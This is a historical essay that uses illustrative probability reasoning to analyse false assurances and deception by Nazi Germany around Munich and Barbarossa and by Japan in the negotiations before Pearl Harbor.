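In August 1938 the Luftwaffe invited General Joseph Vuillemin, chief of the French air staff, to tour its factories and airfields. The manufacturer Ernst Heinkel, one of the hosts, later said that the Germans had a prototype fighter, the He 100, fly past at full speed while Vuillemin was in a very slow liaison aircraft. Two senior Luftwaffe officers then talked in front of him about nonexistent assembly lines for the fighter. Vuillemin told the French ambassador that in a war his air force would not last more than about two weeks. The French air force was weak that summer, so the visit confirmed a fear he already had. British planners also feared German bombers, which they expected to kill hundreds of thousands of people. But in September Hellmuth Felmy, the Luftwaffe general responsible for planning an air war against Britain, reported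 that he lacked the means to wage a decisive one.

Some British officials were ready to promote Hitler's assurances. On 6 September, in *Extract from a letter from Nevile Henderson, British Ambassador in Germany*, Henderson (1938) judged Hitler about equally likely to announce peace or war at the coming Nuremberg rally. He was betting on peace, and if he was right he wanted the British papers to "write up Hitler as an apostle of Peace". Presumably he hoped that praise would hold Hitler to it. A reader who started from Henderson's even odds and gave a peaceful statement the illustrative ratio of 0.89 used earlier would still have put the chance of war at 47%.

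On 15 September Chamberlain flew to see Hitler at Berchtesgaden and agreed in principle that the Sudeten Germans could secede from Czechoslovakia. Two days later Hitler told an interviewer that he had eighty million people to provide for and that "it would be madness to try to add other peoples to Germany" (the passage is on Ohio State University's list). When Chamberlain came back on 22 September with Czech consent, Hitler demanded that German troops occupy the Sudetenland by 1 October, the date in Keitel's order.

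On 26 September Hitler told a huge crowd in Berlin that once Germany had the Sudetenland there would be "no more territorial problems for Germany in Europe" (Hitler, 1938, *Extract from a speech, declaring that the Germans want peace*). He said that when the Czechs had settled with their other minorities, he would have no further interest in their state and would guarantee it, adding, "We don't want any Czechs!" A few lines later he said that his patience was at an end and that Beneš had to choose between peace and war. Elsewhere in the speech he called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe.

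Hitler offered evidence that he kept his word, both as a friend and as an enemy. According to *Fateful Day*, a New Zealand Herald report on Papers Past, he said the understanding with Poland had done more for peace than all the speeches at Geneva. He also recalled that the Austrian chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, had failed to understand his demands: "He was removed and my promise was fulfilled."

A threat alone gives the other side little reason to concede, since whoever makes it may be back next month with another. An assurance alone gives it no reason to concede at all. A rough sum shows how the two combine. Let W be the cost to Britain of fighting now, S the cost of letting Germany have the Sudetenland, L the cost of a war fought later, and q the chance that the assurance is true. Conceding is cheaper than fighting when

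S + (1 − q) × L < W

The air displays and the ultimatum raised W, the loss Britain expected from going to war now, and the promise of no more demands raised q, the probability that Hitler was telling the truth, as Chamberlain judged it. To illustrate, suppose that W is 100 and S, the loss from conceding, is 10. If a later war would also bring a loss of 100, conceding is the better choice once q passes 10%, so Hitler only needed Chamberlain to think that he might be telling the truth. If the loss would be 150, because Germany would have grown stronger, q has to pass 40%. If it would be 80, because Britain would have rearmed, conceding is better even when q is zero. This calculation counts only British losses. The Czechs, who were not given a seat at the conference, would have put S far higher.

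"We don't want any Czechs!" was true in the same sense as Hitler's rejection of Germanisation in 1933, but it was worthless as a promise about frontiers. He had told his commanders that he wanted to take Czech land and expel two million people from it.

### From Munich to Prague

The leaders of Germany, Britain, France and Italy met at Munich on 29 September and agreed that German troops would occupy the Sudetenland in stages between 1 and 10 October. This gave Hitler nearly everything he had demanded in public, though much less than he had ordered in private. The publisher's summary of Domarus's *Hitler. Speeches and proclamations 1932-1945* says that the outcome humiliated him and that he then gave orders to prepare the occupation of the rest of Czechoslovakia.

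The next morning Chamberlain persuaded Hitler to sign a short declaration. It described the Munich agreement and the 1935 naval agreement as symbols of the two peoples' desire never to go to war with each other again, and promised consultation on any differences. The American broadcaster Kaltenborn (1938), in *I Broadcast the Crisis*, printed it as "The Anglo-German Peace Pact", although it bound neither side to do anything except talk. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Peace for our Time* (1938), Chamberlain spoke with relief at the airfield and then, in Downing Street, praised the settlement with the famous phrase "peace for our time". His parliamentary aide, Lord Dunglass, long afterwards recalled him saying more coolly that if Hitler kept to the declaration, well and good, and if he broke it, the Americans would see what kind of man he was. On that view, Hitler gave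 up little by signing, but would reveal something about himself if he broke his word.

On 5 October Hitler promised Europe that it could enjoy Christmas "as a real feast of peace", according to *Status Regained* (1938) in Papers Past. Four days later, according to Ohio State University's list, he said that Germany had no demands to make of its neighbours. On 21 October he ordered the armed forces to be ready to smash the remainder of Czechoslovakia at any time if its policy became hostile. In December Keitel added that they must do it with peacetime units and without mobilising, so that the outside world would see only an act of pacification. Like the orders of the following April for attacking Poland, the plan hid the signs that a foreign observer would have looked for.

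Hitler explained his peace speeches to a closed gathering of German editors and publishers in Munich on 10 November 1938. *Rede Hitlers vor der deutschen Presse (10. November 1938)* (Treue, 1958) reproduces the text, and *Speech to Nazi Press Corps* (Hitler, 1938) is a recording of four minutes of it, held by Michigan State University. He said circumstances had forced him to talk almost only of peace for decades. He had been able to win back Germany's freedom bit by bit, and give it the weapons needed for each next step, only by constantly stressing its wish for peace. The drawback, he said, was that many Germans had come to think the regime wanted peace under all circumstances, and the press would have to prepare them for the use of force.

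Only four days earlier, Hitler had told the public that Germany was like a hedgehog, which attacks nobody who leaves it alone. In January 1935 he had used the drawback of peace propaganda as proof of his sincerity, asking an interviewer whether anyone could preach peace to a people for ten years and then suddenly launch them into war. It was a good argument, because peace propaganda creates a problem for an aggressor, who will one day need the people to fight, that it does not create for a peaceful government. When an armoured column drove through Berlin on 27 September 1938, the crowds watched in silence. But Hitler controlled the newspapers, and he thought he could undo the effect when he needed to. A foreign government could not have relied on his peace propaganda as evidence of sincerity without knowing how quickly he could reverse its effect.

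The speech to the editors comes closer to a confession than anything else in the case. Like Goebbels's talk of April 1940, it cannot be taken entirely at face value. Hitler liked to make his career look planned, and he was also rebuking his audience for being soft. But he had no reason to invent the difficulty he was complaining about.

In March 1939 Germany pressed Slovak politicians to declare independence from Prague, and they did so on the 14th. That night the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, an elderly judge with a weak heart, went to Berlin. Hitler told him the invasion would begin at six in the morning, and Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha signed his country over at about four. Hitler's proclamation on the occupation, also on Ohio State University's list, declared that Bohemia and Moravia had belonged to the German people's living space for a thousand years and that Germany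 was acting for the "general peace".

### Was Chamberlain deceived?

Three journalists writing as "Cato" condemned Chamberlain in *Guilty Men* (1940) for trusting Hitler and failing to rearm. Churchill made a similar case in 1948, and the argument continues. Peden's *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* traces how a "revisionist" school began to defend Chamberlain in the 1960s, before the government opened its files, and how critics later used much the same archives to condemn him again.

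The best evidence that Hitler deceived Chamberlain comes from Chamberlain himself. After Berchtesgaden he wrote to his sister Ida that, despite the hardness and ruthlessness he thought he saw in Hitler's face, Hitler struck him as "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". On 24 September, just after Hitler had raised his demands, Chamberlain told the cabinet that Hitler would not deliberately deceive a man whom he respected and with whom he had been negotiating. Chamberlain had no expertise in reading faces, and he was flattered. He also took Hitler's apparent regard for him as evidence of good faith, though Hitler could easily fake it.

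Chamberlain had decided not to fight for Czechoslovakia six months before he met Hitler. On 20 March 1938 he told his sister Ida that anyone who looked at the map could see that neither Britain nor France could save the Czechs from being overrun. The chiefs of staff advised that month that no pressure Britain and its possible allies could apply, by land, sea or air, would stop Germany from defeating the Czechoslovak army. The previous November, a week after the Hossbach meeting, they had warned that they could not foresee a time when Britain would be strong enough to fight Germany, Italy and Japan together. On 20 September 1938 General Hastings Ismay, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, wrote that if war had to come, it would be better to fight in six to twelve months' time than at once.

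British arms spending fits this advice. It rose from about £137 million in 1935 to about £400 million in 1938 and roughly £700 million in 1939. Germany spent more than twice as large a share of its national income on arms in 1938, so Britain was not catching up in every respect. But Britain gained a lot in fighters and radar, which it needed most to survive an attack. At the time of Munich the Royal Air Force had only a few squadrons of modern fighters, and most of the Hurricanes and Spitfires that won the Battle of Britain came later.

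The political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008) that British leaders recognised the Nazi threat early and did not expect concessions to avert an eventual war. By 1936 these leaders believed that the balance of power had shifted towards Germany and that British rearmament would shift it back by the end of the decade. On this account, appeasement postponed a confrontation until Britain was better prepared for it. If they are right, Hitler's assurances hardly mattered, because the British would have made concessions whether or not they believed him.

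The theory fits the military advisers well, and also Vansittart, who according to Peden wanted diplomacy to gain time too. It does not fit Chamberlain in the autumn of 1938. If he had been buying time to rearm, he would have wanted to use it, but on 31 October he complained to the cabinet of a "false emphasis" on rearmament, as though Munich had made it necessary to add to the programmes. He hoped that détente would let Britain slow down. He approved more fighters, but the government did not commit to equipping a large army for the Continent until February 1939, or introduce conscription until April. Among the historians Peden surveys, James Levy (not the Levy who co-wrote the theory) defends the policy but thinks its main purpose was to prevent a war, and that delaying one came second. Zara Steiner accepts that Chamberlain was preparing for the worst, but still thinks he fatally misread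 Hitler.

It is also debatable whether the year between Munich and the war helped Britain and France, since Germany used it too. By taking Prague, Germany acquired the equipment of a large modern army, including 469 tanks by Hitler's own count, and Czech-built tanks equipped much of three German armoured divisions in France in 1940. Britain and France lost an ally with strong frontier defences, and in August 1939 the Soviet Union made a pact with Germany. Churchill claimed that a coalition could easily have stopped Hitler in 1938. Peden reports Donald Watt's objection that this claim rests on counterfactuals nobody can settle, such as whether German officers would have overthrown Hitler. Andrew Stedman examined the main alternatives to appeasement and concluded that none would have deterred Hitler.

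Hitler deceived Chamberlain about what would follow Munich, but the deception probably did not decide the outcome there. Given the military advice, Chamberlain might well have conceded the Sudetenland even if he had thought Hitler a liar. But he would have acted differently over the following winter, when Hitler's assurance was the main reason to think Britain could wait and see.

### Taylor, and whether Hitler had anything to lie about

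In *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), the British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that Hitler had no plan of conquest and was an opportunist who waited for others to offer him openings. Taylor read the Hossbach meeting as a manoeuvre in domestic politics, meant to win conservatives over to more arms spending. In his account, Hitler moved into Austria only because Schuschnigg suddenly called a plebiscite on independence, and the German army had to improvise the invasion. Taylor regarded the orders to attack Czechoslovakia as part of a bluff, and the occupation of Prague as an unplanned by-product of the crisis in Slovakia.

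Hugh Trevor-Roper replied that Taylor had ignored what Hitler wrote and said over twenty years, from *Mein Kampf* onwards, about conquering living space in the East. The Marxist historian Tim Mason objected that Taylor had left out Nazism itself, and with it the domestic pressures that pushed the regime towards war. The German periodical APuZ (1962) printed a critical review by Gotthard Jasper. Its editors noted that certain circles in West Germany were using Taylor's book to demand that history clear Hitler of blame. Taylor had not set out to excuse Hitler, and the way others used his book does not show that his argument was wrong.

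Hitler's military orders suggest that he was not just bluffing over Czechoslovakia. In the directive of 30 May 1938, he told Keitel that he had decided to destroy the whole state. The directive was secret, and he had no need to tell Keitel this in order to frighten Chamberlain into giving him the Sudetenland. He ordered preparations to eliminate the rest of the country on 21 October 1938, after the bluff, if it was one, had already succeeded. Taylor was right that Hitler had no fixed date for entering Prague, but German officials had helped to create the Slovak crisis that gave him the chance. Many historians have since concluded that Hitler had firm aims and flexible means, which is also the most natural reading of the Hossbach notes.

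If Taylor were wholly right, historians would need more care in calling the speeches lies, because a statement is a lie only if the speaker thinks it is false. The denial of May 1938 was honest. "I will no longer be interested in the Czech State" was a lie when Hitler said it in September, because his order to destroy that state was still in force. His promise that there would be no more territorial problems is harder to classify, because he may not yet have decided what he would demand of Poland. On Taylor's view, he made that promise before he had made up his mind. That is still misleading, since a promise implies that the speaker has decided. Even if Hitler was an opportunist rather than a liar, Chamberlain would have been no safer relying on his word, because Hitler would have broken it once something better came along.

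### What changed British minds

Chamberlain's first response to the occupation of Prague was weak. On 15 March he told the Commons that Britain's promised guarantee of Czechoslovakia had lapsed because the Slovaks had dissolved the state it covered. Halifax, now foreign secretary, was much angrier, as were many Conservative MPs and the public. At Birmingham on 17 March Chamberlain went through Hitler's assurances of the previous September and asked whether the occupation was the last attack on a small state or a step towards dominating the world by force. He wrote to his sister Hilda that he could not deal with Hitler after Hitler had discarded his own assurances.

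The broken promise mattered, but Hitler had broken promises before. What was new was that the people he had taken over were not Germans. Until then, two theories of Hitler had predicted the same behaviour. A nationalist who wanted all Germans in one state would have entered the Rhineland and demanded Austria and the Sudetenland, and so would a conqueror who was starting with the easy places. Each step therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two theories, however much it alarmed people. A nationalist had very little reason to occupy Prague. Suppose that someone in February 1939 gave the conqueror theory a 25% chance, and thought the occupation had a 50% chance of happening if that theory was true and a 2% chance if it was false. The ratio is 25, and the estimate rises to 89%. (These figures are illustrative too.)

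Churchill had argued for the conqueror theory for years, but Peden notes that he failed to convince the Commons until the Germans took Prague. The government was then so convinced that it began to believe false alarms. On 17 March the Romanian minister in London, Viorel Tilea, reported that Germany had given his country something close to an ultimatum, but his own government denied it. At the end of the month a British journalist just back from Berlin warned that an attack on Poland might be imminent, although Hitler had not yet ordered the preparations. Britain gave Poland its guarantee on 31 March.

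In his Reichstag speech of 28 April, Hitler said he deeply regretted hearing that the British prime minister could no longer trust German assurances.

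## The German attack on the Soviet Union and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, 1941

In his speech of 28 April 1939, Hitler replied to President Roosevelt, who had asked him to promise not to attack about thirty named countries. Hitler read the list aloud, to laughter, and offered an assurance to any of them that wanted one. Denmark, Estonia and Latvia signed non-aggression pacts with Germany within six weeks, while Norway, Sweden and Finland declined. On 9 April 1940 German troops invaded Denmark and Norway but left Sweden alone. Denmark's pact had no visible effect on the decision. Hitler wanted Norway for its harbours and for the route by which Germany got its iron ore, and he wanted Danish airfields on the way there.

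Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact on 23 August 1939, with a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between them. Over the next two years the Soviet Union sent Germany grain and oil in exchange for machinery and weapons. Hitler needed the arrangement while he was fighting in the west, so Stalin had good reason to expect him to keep it, whatever he thought of Hitler's honesty. That need weakened when France surrendered in June 1940, and on 31 July Hitler told his senior commanders that he meant to destroy the Soviet Union the following spring.

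### A feint for Sea Lion

Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, arrived in Berlin on 12 November 1940 for talks about the future of the German-Soviet partnership. On the same day Hitler signed a directive ordering preparations in the east to continue whatever the talks produced. Directive No. 21 of 18 December named the planned invasion Barbarossa and required forces to be ready by 15 May 1941. According to the text in German History in Documents and Images, Hitler told commanders to brief as few officers as possible, as late as possible, because discovery might bring "most serious political and military disadvantages". Three weeks later his government signed new trade and frontier agreements with Moscow.

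Germany could keep its invasion plan secret but could not hide the three million men who were to carry it out, so it needed a cover story. Hitler chose one at a conference on 3 February 1941. According to the minutes, which a prosecutor read out at Nuremberg (transcript on PHDN), the army would carry out its build-up in the east "as a feint for Sea Lion", the planned invasion of Britain, and for the coming attack on Greece. Twelve days later Keitel ordered a two-stage deception. Until about the middle of April, the Germans would suggest that they were still preparing to land in Britain. After that, when they could no longer hide the trains going east, they would present the build-up there as the greatest deception in the history of war, meant to distract the British from the landing.

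A Soviet agent who counted German trains would then be confirming the cover story that Germany was preparing to invade Britain. To make the story more convincing, the High Command staged two sham operations, Shark and Harpoon, in which German forces in France and Norway pretended to prepare to cross to Britain. The historian Earl Ziemke, in *Stalin Deceived*, thinks the Germans meant the two operations to deceive everybody, including the countries they expected to recruit as allies.

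Germany also used smaller deceptions. When the Soviet government wanted to mark out the common border, a German official promised to arrange it shortly. In his telegram, included in the *Analytical List of Documents*, a guide to captured German papers in the online archive ibiblio, he explained that he was trying to delay a survey by a joint commission, whose members would presumably have seen the troops. On 13 June Goebbels published an article hinting that the German capture of Crete from the air had been a rehearsal for invading Britain. He then had the police confiscate the newspaper so that foreign journalists would think he had blundered. On 18 June Germany signed another non-aggression pact, this one with Turkey, which helped to secure its southern flank for the invasion four days later.

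### The ultimatum

Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, gives the number of German divisions in the east as 34 in early March, 59 on 23 April and 100 on 5 June. A hundred divisions were more than a feint needed, and the story about Britain was becoming less believable. But by then Stalin and most of the foreign governments watching thought Hitler was going to make demands, perhaps for more grain and oil or for control of Ukraine, and had massed the troops to frighten Stalin into accepting them.

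Stalin could reasonably expect Hitler to make demands before attacking. Hitler had done so with Austria, Czechoslovakia and Poland, and two of the three had given way. Demands would give Stalin a chance to bargain, and perhaps to drag out the bargaining until it was too late in the year to invade. An essay on Weapons and Warfare argues that Soviet agents kept reporting both that war was coming and that blackmail was coming, and that if the reports of blackmail were true, the reports of war could still be false.

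The odds rule shows why expecting an ultimatum was so damaging. Suppose, for illustration, that in the spring Stalin gave a 10% chance to an attack without warning, 40% to an ultimatum and 50% to a deployment that had nothing to do with him. Suppose also that a hundred divisions had a 90% chance of appearing on the border if Germany planned an attack or an ultimatum, and a 10% chance if it planned neither. Once the divisions appear, the chance of the harmless explanation falls from 50% to 10%, but the chance of an attack without warning rises only from 10% to 18%, while the chance of an ultimatum rises from 40% to 72%. Someone who reasoned this way would have noticed the build-up, taken it seriously and still not expected an attack without warning.

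Historians disagree about whether the Germans planted the rumour. Barton Whaley believed they did. But many Germans who didn't know the secret had reached the same conclusion on their own, so the rumour could have spread without anyone planting it.

### The warnings, and Stalin's answers to them

Stalin received several warnings of the German attack. Sumner Welles, the American under-secretary of state, passed one on to the Soviet ambassador in March 1941, and Churchill sent another in April. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy with friends in the German embassy in Tokyo, reported several times in May and June that an attack was close. *What Stalin Knew* (2005), by the former CIA officer David Murphy, also lists reports from border troops, railway police and the officers who watched foreign embassies. HistoryNet's review quotes Murphy's remark that even Stalin's most servile officials found it "difficult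 to choke off the constant flow of intelligence reporting". One report, which the Russian Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)* dates to 20 June, gave the day of the attack as the 21st or 22nd.

Stalin had some good reasons to discount the warnings. Britain was desperate for an ally, so Churchill would have wanted him to believe in a German attack whether or not one was coming, which made Churchill's warning weak evidence. Several agents had named dates in the spring that passed without an attack. The dates were probably right when the agents reported them, because Hitler had planned to attack in the middle of May and then postponed, but Stalin saw them as proof that somebody was feeding him false stories. Hitler had also written that Germany must avoid a war on two fronts. On 10 May Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the Nazi party, flew alone to Scotland to propose peace, and Stalin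 suspected the British of negotiating behind his back.

Stalin's other reasons for dismissing the warnings were worse. General Filipp Golikov, who headed military intelligence and whose predecessors had been shot, sent him a paper in March that described the German plan quite accurately but concluded that talk of war that spring was disinformation from the British or perhaps the Germans. On 17 June the head of state security forwarded a report from an agent inside the German Air Ministry that preparations for the attack were complete. Stalin wrote an obscenity on it and called the agent a disinformer.

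Murphy also prints two letters that Hitler supposedly sent Stalin, on 31 December 1940 and 14 May 1941. In them Hitler explains that he has moved his divisions to Poland to keep them away from the British, gives his word of honour as head of state that he has no designs on the Soviet Union, and asks Stalin not to respond if a disobedient German general provokes him. If genuine, they would be the most direct false assurance in the case. But nobody has produced an original from a German or Russian archive, and the texts came out in Russia in the 1990s without a traceable source. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the Soviet general staff in 1941, told interviewers in the 1960s that Stalin had spoken of a reassuring letter from Hitler with much the same explanation. Hitler may have sent a letter of some kind, but the published wording is not safe to quote as his.

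### The TASS statement

On 14 June 1941 Soviet newspapers printed a statement by the official news agency, TASS. In the translation of Pravda's *None so Deaf as Will Not Hear* (1941), TASS says that Germany has made no demands, that both countries are keeping the pact and that rumours of a German attack are groundless. With this statement, the Soviet government itself also supplied a cover story for the German troop movements. The version that New Zealand papers carried two days later, Papers Past's *Moscow's Denial*, describes the movements as "apparently connected with purposes not related to Russia".

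Stalin was probably trying to get the Germans to respond. One person told the oral history project Centropa that "smart people" at the time took the statement as a trick to make the Germans confirm the pact in public. The Germans did not reply, and their newspapers did not print the statement. Hitler spent that day going over the final invasion plans with his commanders.

Hitler had issued dozens of denials in the past, so his silence was a bad sign. It was not conclusive, because a government about to present an ultimatum would also have kept quiet to worry the other side. The passing of time was more informative. If Hitler was planning an ultimatum, his demands had to arrive early enough in the summer for him to carry out the threat. Assuming a 50% chance that they would have arrived by mid-June, their absence would have raised the chance of an attack without warning from 18% to 28% on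 the earlier figures, and each further quiet week would have raised it more. Stalin seems to have concluded the opposite, that there was still time because Hitler had not yet made any demands.

Meanwhile, Stalin was sincerely reassuring Hitler. Soviet trains kept delivering grain to Germany until the last night before the invasion, and Soviet gunners had orders not to fire on German reconnaissance aircraft. The German ambassador in Moscow, Friedrich Werner von der Schulenburg, correctly reported on 24 May that Soviet policy was to avoid a conflict. But Hitler wanted Soviet land and resources, so knowing that Stalin wanted peace gave him no reason to call off the attack.

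On the evening of 21 June a German soldier, Alfred Liskov, crossed the border and told the Soviets that the invasion would begin within hours. BooksDirect's *Codeword Barbarossa*, the publisher's summary of Whaley's book, describes a midnight alert to the border troops that came too late. The alert told them not to give way to provocations. Germany attacked before dawn, and Schulenburg delivered the declaration of war to Molotov afterwards. In his broadcast to the Soviet people that day, *Reaction to German Invasion of 1941*, Molotov (1941) complained that the Germans had attacked without presenting any claims.

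### Tokyo's deadlines

Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937. In July 1941 it moved troops into southern Indochina, and the United States froze Japanese assets, which cut off most of Japan's oil. The Japanese ambassador in Washington, Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura, had been holding talks with Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, since the spring. Hull wanted Japanese troops out of China, while the Japanese government wanted oil shipments to resume and American help for the Chinese government to end.

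On 6 September Japan's ministers and military chiefs met before the emperor and agreed to negotiate and prepare for war at the same time. *Memoirs of Prince Konoye* reproduces the plan that Fumimaro Konoye, the prime minister, put to the meeting. Japan would complete its preparations by about the end of October and meanwhile use "every possible diplomatic means" to win its minimum demands. If there was no reasonable hope of that by early October, it would decide for war. That same day Konoye told the American ambassador, Joseph Grew, that he wholeheartedly accepted the four principles Hull was insisting on, including respect for other countries' territory. According to ibiblio's *Discussion With Japan 1941*, the State Department's account of the talks, the Japanese foreign minister later explained that Konoye had meant "in principle".

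This may not have been simply a lie, since Konoye was also pressing hard for a personal meeting with Roosevelt and had a ship waiting to take him to it. He resigned in October after failing to get the army to consider withdrawing from China, and the army minister, General Hideki Tojo, replaced him.

A second conference before the emperor, on 5 November, settled what Japan would offer and for how long. Under Proposal A, Japan would withdraw from most of China after a peace treaty but keep troops in some areas for a "suitable period". The new foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, told Nomura to explain vaguely, if the Americans asked, that this meant about twenty-five years. Under the smaller Proposal B, Japan would pull its troops back from southern to northern Indochina, and the United States would restore trade, supply oil and stop obstructing a settlement with China. If the Americans accepted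 neither in time, Japan would go to war. These details come from the judgment of the Tokyo war crimes tribunal, on ibiblio. Togo gave Nomura until 25 November to get an agreement signed and told him to keep the deadline from the Americans.

The Americans had broken the Japanese diplomatic cipher, and the US Navy translated Togo's cable about the 25th on the day he sent it, as the copy on ibiblio shows. On 22 November Togo extended the deadline to the 29th and added that afterwards "things are automatically going to happen". That phrase is in a chronology of the decrypts published by the US Navy.

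### Kurusu in Washington

Nomura had asked for help, and Togo sent him Saburo Kurusu, an experienced diplomat with an American wife. The US government held a trans-Pacific plane at Hong Kong so that Kurusu could catch it. His postwar memoir, *Saburo Kurusu's Memoir of the Weeks before Pearl Harbor* (Kurusu, 2016), describes leaving in a Japanese navy bomber on 5 November and landing at a naval air station on Formosa, where he saw aircraft parked wing to wing and crews in high spirits. He reached Washington on 15 November with no new terms, and he and Nomura presented Proposal B on the 20th.

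Hull rejected Japan's proposal on 26 November and gave its envoys a broad counter-proposal that required Japan to leave China and Indochina. Six Japanese aircraft carriers were already at sea. They had left a remote bay in the Kuril Islands that morning by Tokyo time, which was still the evening of the 25th in Washington, so Hull's note cannot have prompted their departure. But the fleet had orders to turn back if the talks succeeded, according to JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, a chronology by the Japanese national archives' centre for Asian records.

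On 28 November Togo cabled the two envoys that the American terms were impossible and that the negotiation would in practice be over in two or three days. He told them to "refrain from giving the impression" that the talks had broken off, and to say that they were waiting for instructions. The Americans read this cable too. On 1 December the Japanese leaders formally decided on war. In Washington that day Kurusu asked Hull why Roosevelt was cutting short a trip. Joseph Ballantine, the State Department official who took the notes, recorded in *Memorandum Regarding a Conversation Between the Secretary of State, the Japanese Ambassador* that Hull gave the Japanese prime minister's loud talk as one reason.

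Washington had already warned its commanders in the Pacific. On 27 November Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, sent the fleet commanders a message that began, "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning." He told them that negotiations had ceased and that he expected Japan to make an aggressive move within a few days, most likely against the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay peninsula or Borneo. The army sent a similar warning to General Walter Short in Hawaii, who thought it was mainly about sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that fewer men could guard them.

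### Ruse or second track

Japanese leaders said afterwards that the talks had been a trick. On the morning of 8 December, a few hours after the attack, Tojo told a committee of the emperor's advisers that "those negotiations were continued only for the sake of strategy". The next day Akira Muto, a senior general at the army ministry, called Kurusu's mission a sort of camouflage. By then an American tabloid had also reported, in a story reproduced by Old Magazine Articles, that the attacking ships were already on their way while Kurusu was stalling.

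Tojo and Muto were speaking soon after the attack had succeeded, and like Hitler when he addressed the editors in 1938, they had an interest in making events look planned. The evidence from before the attack is more mixed. If the talks had been a deception from the start, Togo would have had no reason to extend his deadline by four days, and the navy would have had no reason to give its carriers a recall order. The judges at Tokyo, who were not inclined to be lenient, found that some of the leaders sincerely hoped to get what they wanted through threats and diplomacy. They thought others went along with the talks to satisfy those colleagues and to use the time.

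Japan therefore followed two tracks until about 27 November, when Hull's terms reached Tokyo, negotiating in earnest while it prepared to attack. For the ten days after that, the talks were a ruse. The sincerity of the first phase should not be overrated, since Japan would have preferred to get what it demanded without a war, and Hitler could have said the same at Munich. But the distinction matters to anyone judging talks from outside, as people had to again with the Iranian nuclear negotiations of 2026, because a government on two tracks may still attack even if its diplomats are sincere. Neither side in Washington could have told from the talks alone when the first phase ended.

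The Americans had their own reasons to prolong the talks. Their army and navy chiefs wanted several more months to reinforce the Philippines, and by the State Department's own account, weak defences in the western Pacific were one reason for talking at all.

### What the envoys knew

Nomura and Kurusu knew there was a deadline. On 19 November, in a cable reproduced on ibiblio, they told Tokyo that they were treating the 25th as unalterable and had been hinting to the Americans that they needed an answer within ten days, which was more candid than Togo had wanted. A week later, in another cable on ibiblio, they reported no hope of success within the time limit and worried about what would follow if Japan took "independent action" without first ending the negotiations. They clearly understood that Japan might attack somewhere while they were still talking.

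The tribunal went further and thought that Kurusu showed "a surprising knowledge" of the plan to use the talks as a screen. After seeing Roosevelt on 27 November, he had telephoned the Foreign Ministry, using a code in which the birth of a child stood for a crisis, and heard that the birth was near. Kurusu always denied knowing anything about the attack on Hawaii. *Pearl Harbor at 85* (Jack Buchanan, 2026) cites the US National Security Agency's history in support of Kurusu's denial, which no document has contradicted. The Allies did not put either envoy on trial.

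From 28 November the Japanese envoys knew they were keeping up an appearance, so they took part in a false reassurance. But they did not know where or when Japan would attack, and Tokyo had a practical reason not to tell them, since diplomats who know less are less likely to give something away. Hitler had likewise kept most of his own diplomats uninformed that spring. An ambassador's honest manner is therefore poor evidence of his government's plans, even to a good judge of people.

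### One o'clock on Sunday

Togo sent the final Japanese note in fourteen parts and ordered Nomura to deliver it at 1 p.m. Washington time on Sunday 7 December. The Americans had decrypted most of it by Saturday night. On Sunday morning an army intelligence officer noticed that one o'clock in Washington was shortly after dawn in Hawaii. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, sent a last warning to the Pacific commands. The army's radio link to Honolulu was down, so the warning went there by commercial telegraph, and Short received it after the raid.

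The State Department published its record of the meeting a week later in the Department of State Bulletin, as *Japanese Note to the United States* (1941). Nomura asked for a 1.45 appointment, he and Kurusu arrived at 2.05, and Hull received them at 2.20, about an hour after the first bombs fell. Hull read the note and told them that he had never seen a document so "crowded with infamous falsehoods and distortions", and that in nine months of conversations he had never uttered a word of untruth. That may well have been true, but he had been reading Nomura's instructions throughout those months and already knew what was in the note. According to Buchanan, when Hull asked why one o'clock had been chosen, Nomura said he did not know.

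### The Hague rule

An earlier Japanese attack, on the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in 1904, led to the third Hague Convention of 1907. Under its first article, hostilities between the parties "must not commence without previous and explicit warning", given as either a declaration of war with reasons or an ultimatum that threatened war if the other side refused. The convention set no minimum interval between warning and attack, as the conference had not agreed to the twenty-four hours the Dutch proposed. A government could therefore argue that it had complied if it gave notice a few minutes before it opened fire.

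On 30 November, Japan's leaders discussed how long before the attack to give notice. Tojo reported opinions that the interval should be an hour and a half, an hour or thirty minutes, and everyone agreed that the notice must not spoil the surprise. The final plan allowed twenty minutes. The judges at Tokyo blamed the convention's loose drafting for tempting governments to give so little notice. In Malaya, the Japanese began shelling the beaches at Kota Bharu an hour and twenty minutes before the notice was due.

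In the note delayed by its embassy's slow typists, Japan said only that it thought further talks could not produce an agreement. The note did not declare war, threaten it or even clearly end the negotiations. Japan issued its declaration of war more than eight hours after the raid began. Many Japanese have nonetheless believed that the typists' delay turned a lawful attack into a sneak attack.

The Japan Times' *Pearl Harbor memo sheds light on Japan's failure to make a declaration* (1999) reports that Takeo Iguchi, a former diplomat, found out how the note became so vague. He discovered two earlier drafts in the Foreign Ministry's archive. The draft of 3 December ended the negotiations and held the United States responsible for any consequences, which in diplomatic language was a threat of war. Two days later, both statements had been removed. Iguchi also learned from the army general staff's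 war diary that the army and navy had objected to an ultimatum. An entry for 6 December reads, "Our deceptive diplomacy is steadily proceeding toward success."

Iguchi had a personal stake, because his father was serving at the Washington embassy and shared in the blame. His suspicion that Tokyo garbled the telegrams on purpose is unproven. The newspaper also reports that the military asked to deliver the note at about 3 p.m. on 8 December, a day late, but this may be a mistake for 3 a.m. Tokyo time, which was 1 p.m. on the 7th in Washington. The two drafts are much stronger evidence. They show that officials removed the warning that the Hague rule required, so the note would have lacked it even if it had been delivered on time.

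### Signals in noise, or a clear false story

The two governments that suffered these attacks had made different mistakes.

| | Stalin, June 1941 | Washington, early December 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Is an attack coming? | Not without demands first | Almost certainly |
| When? | After a negotiation, or after Britain's defeat | Within days |
| Where? | Across the western border, mainly into the Ukraine | South-east Asia or the Philippines |

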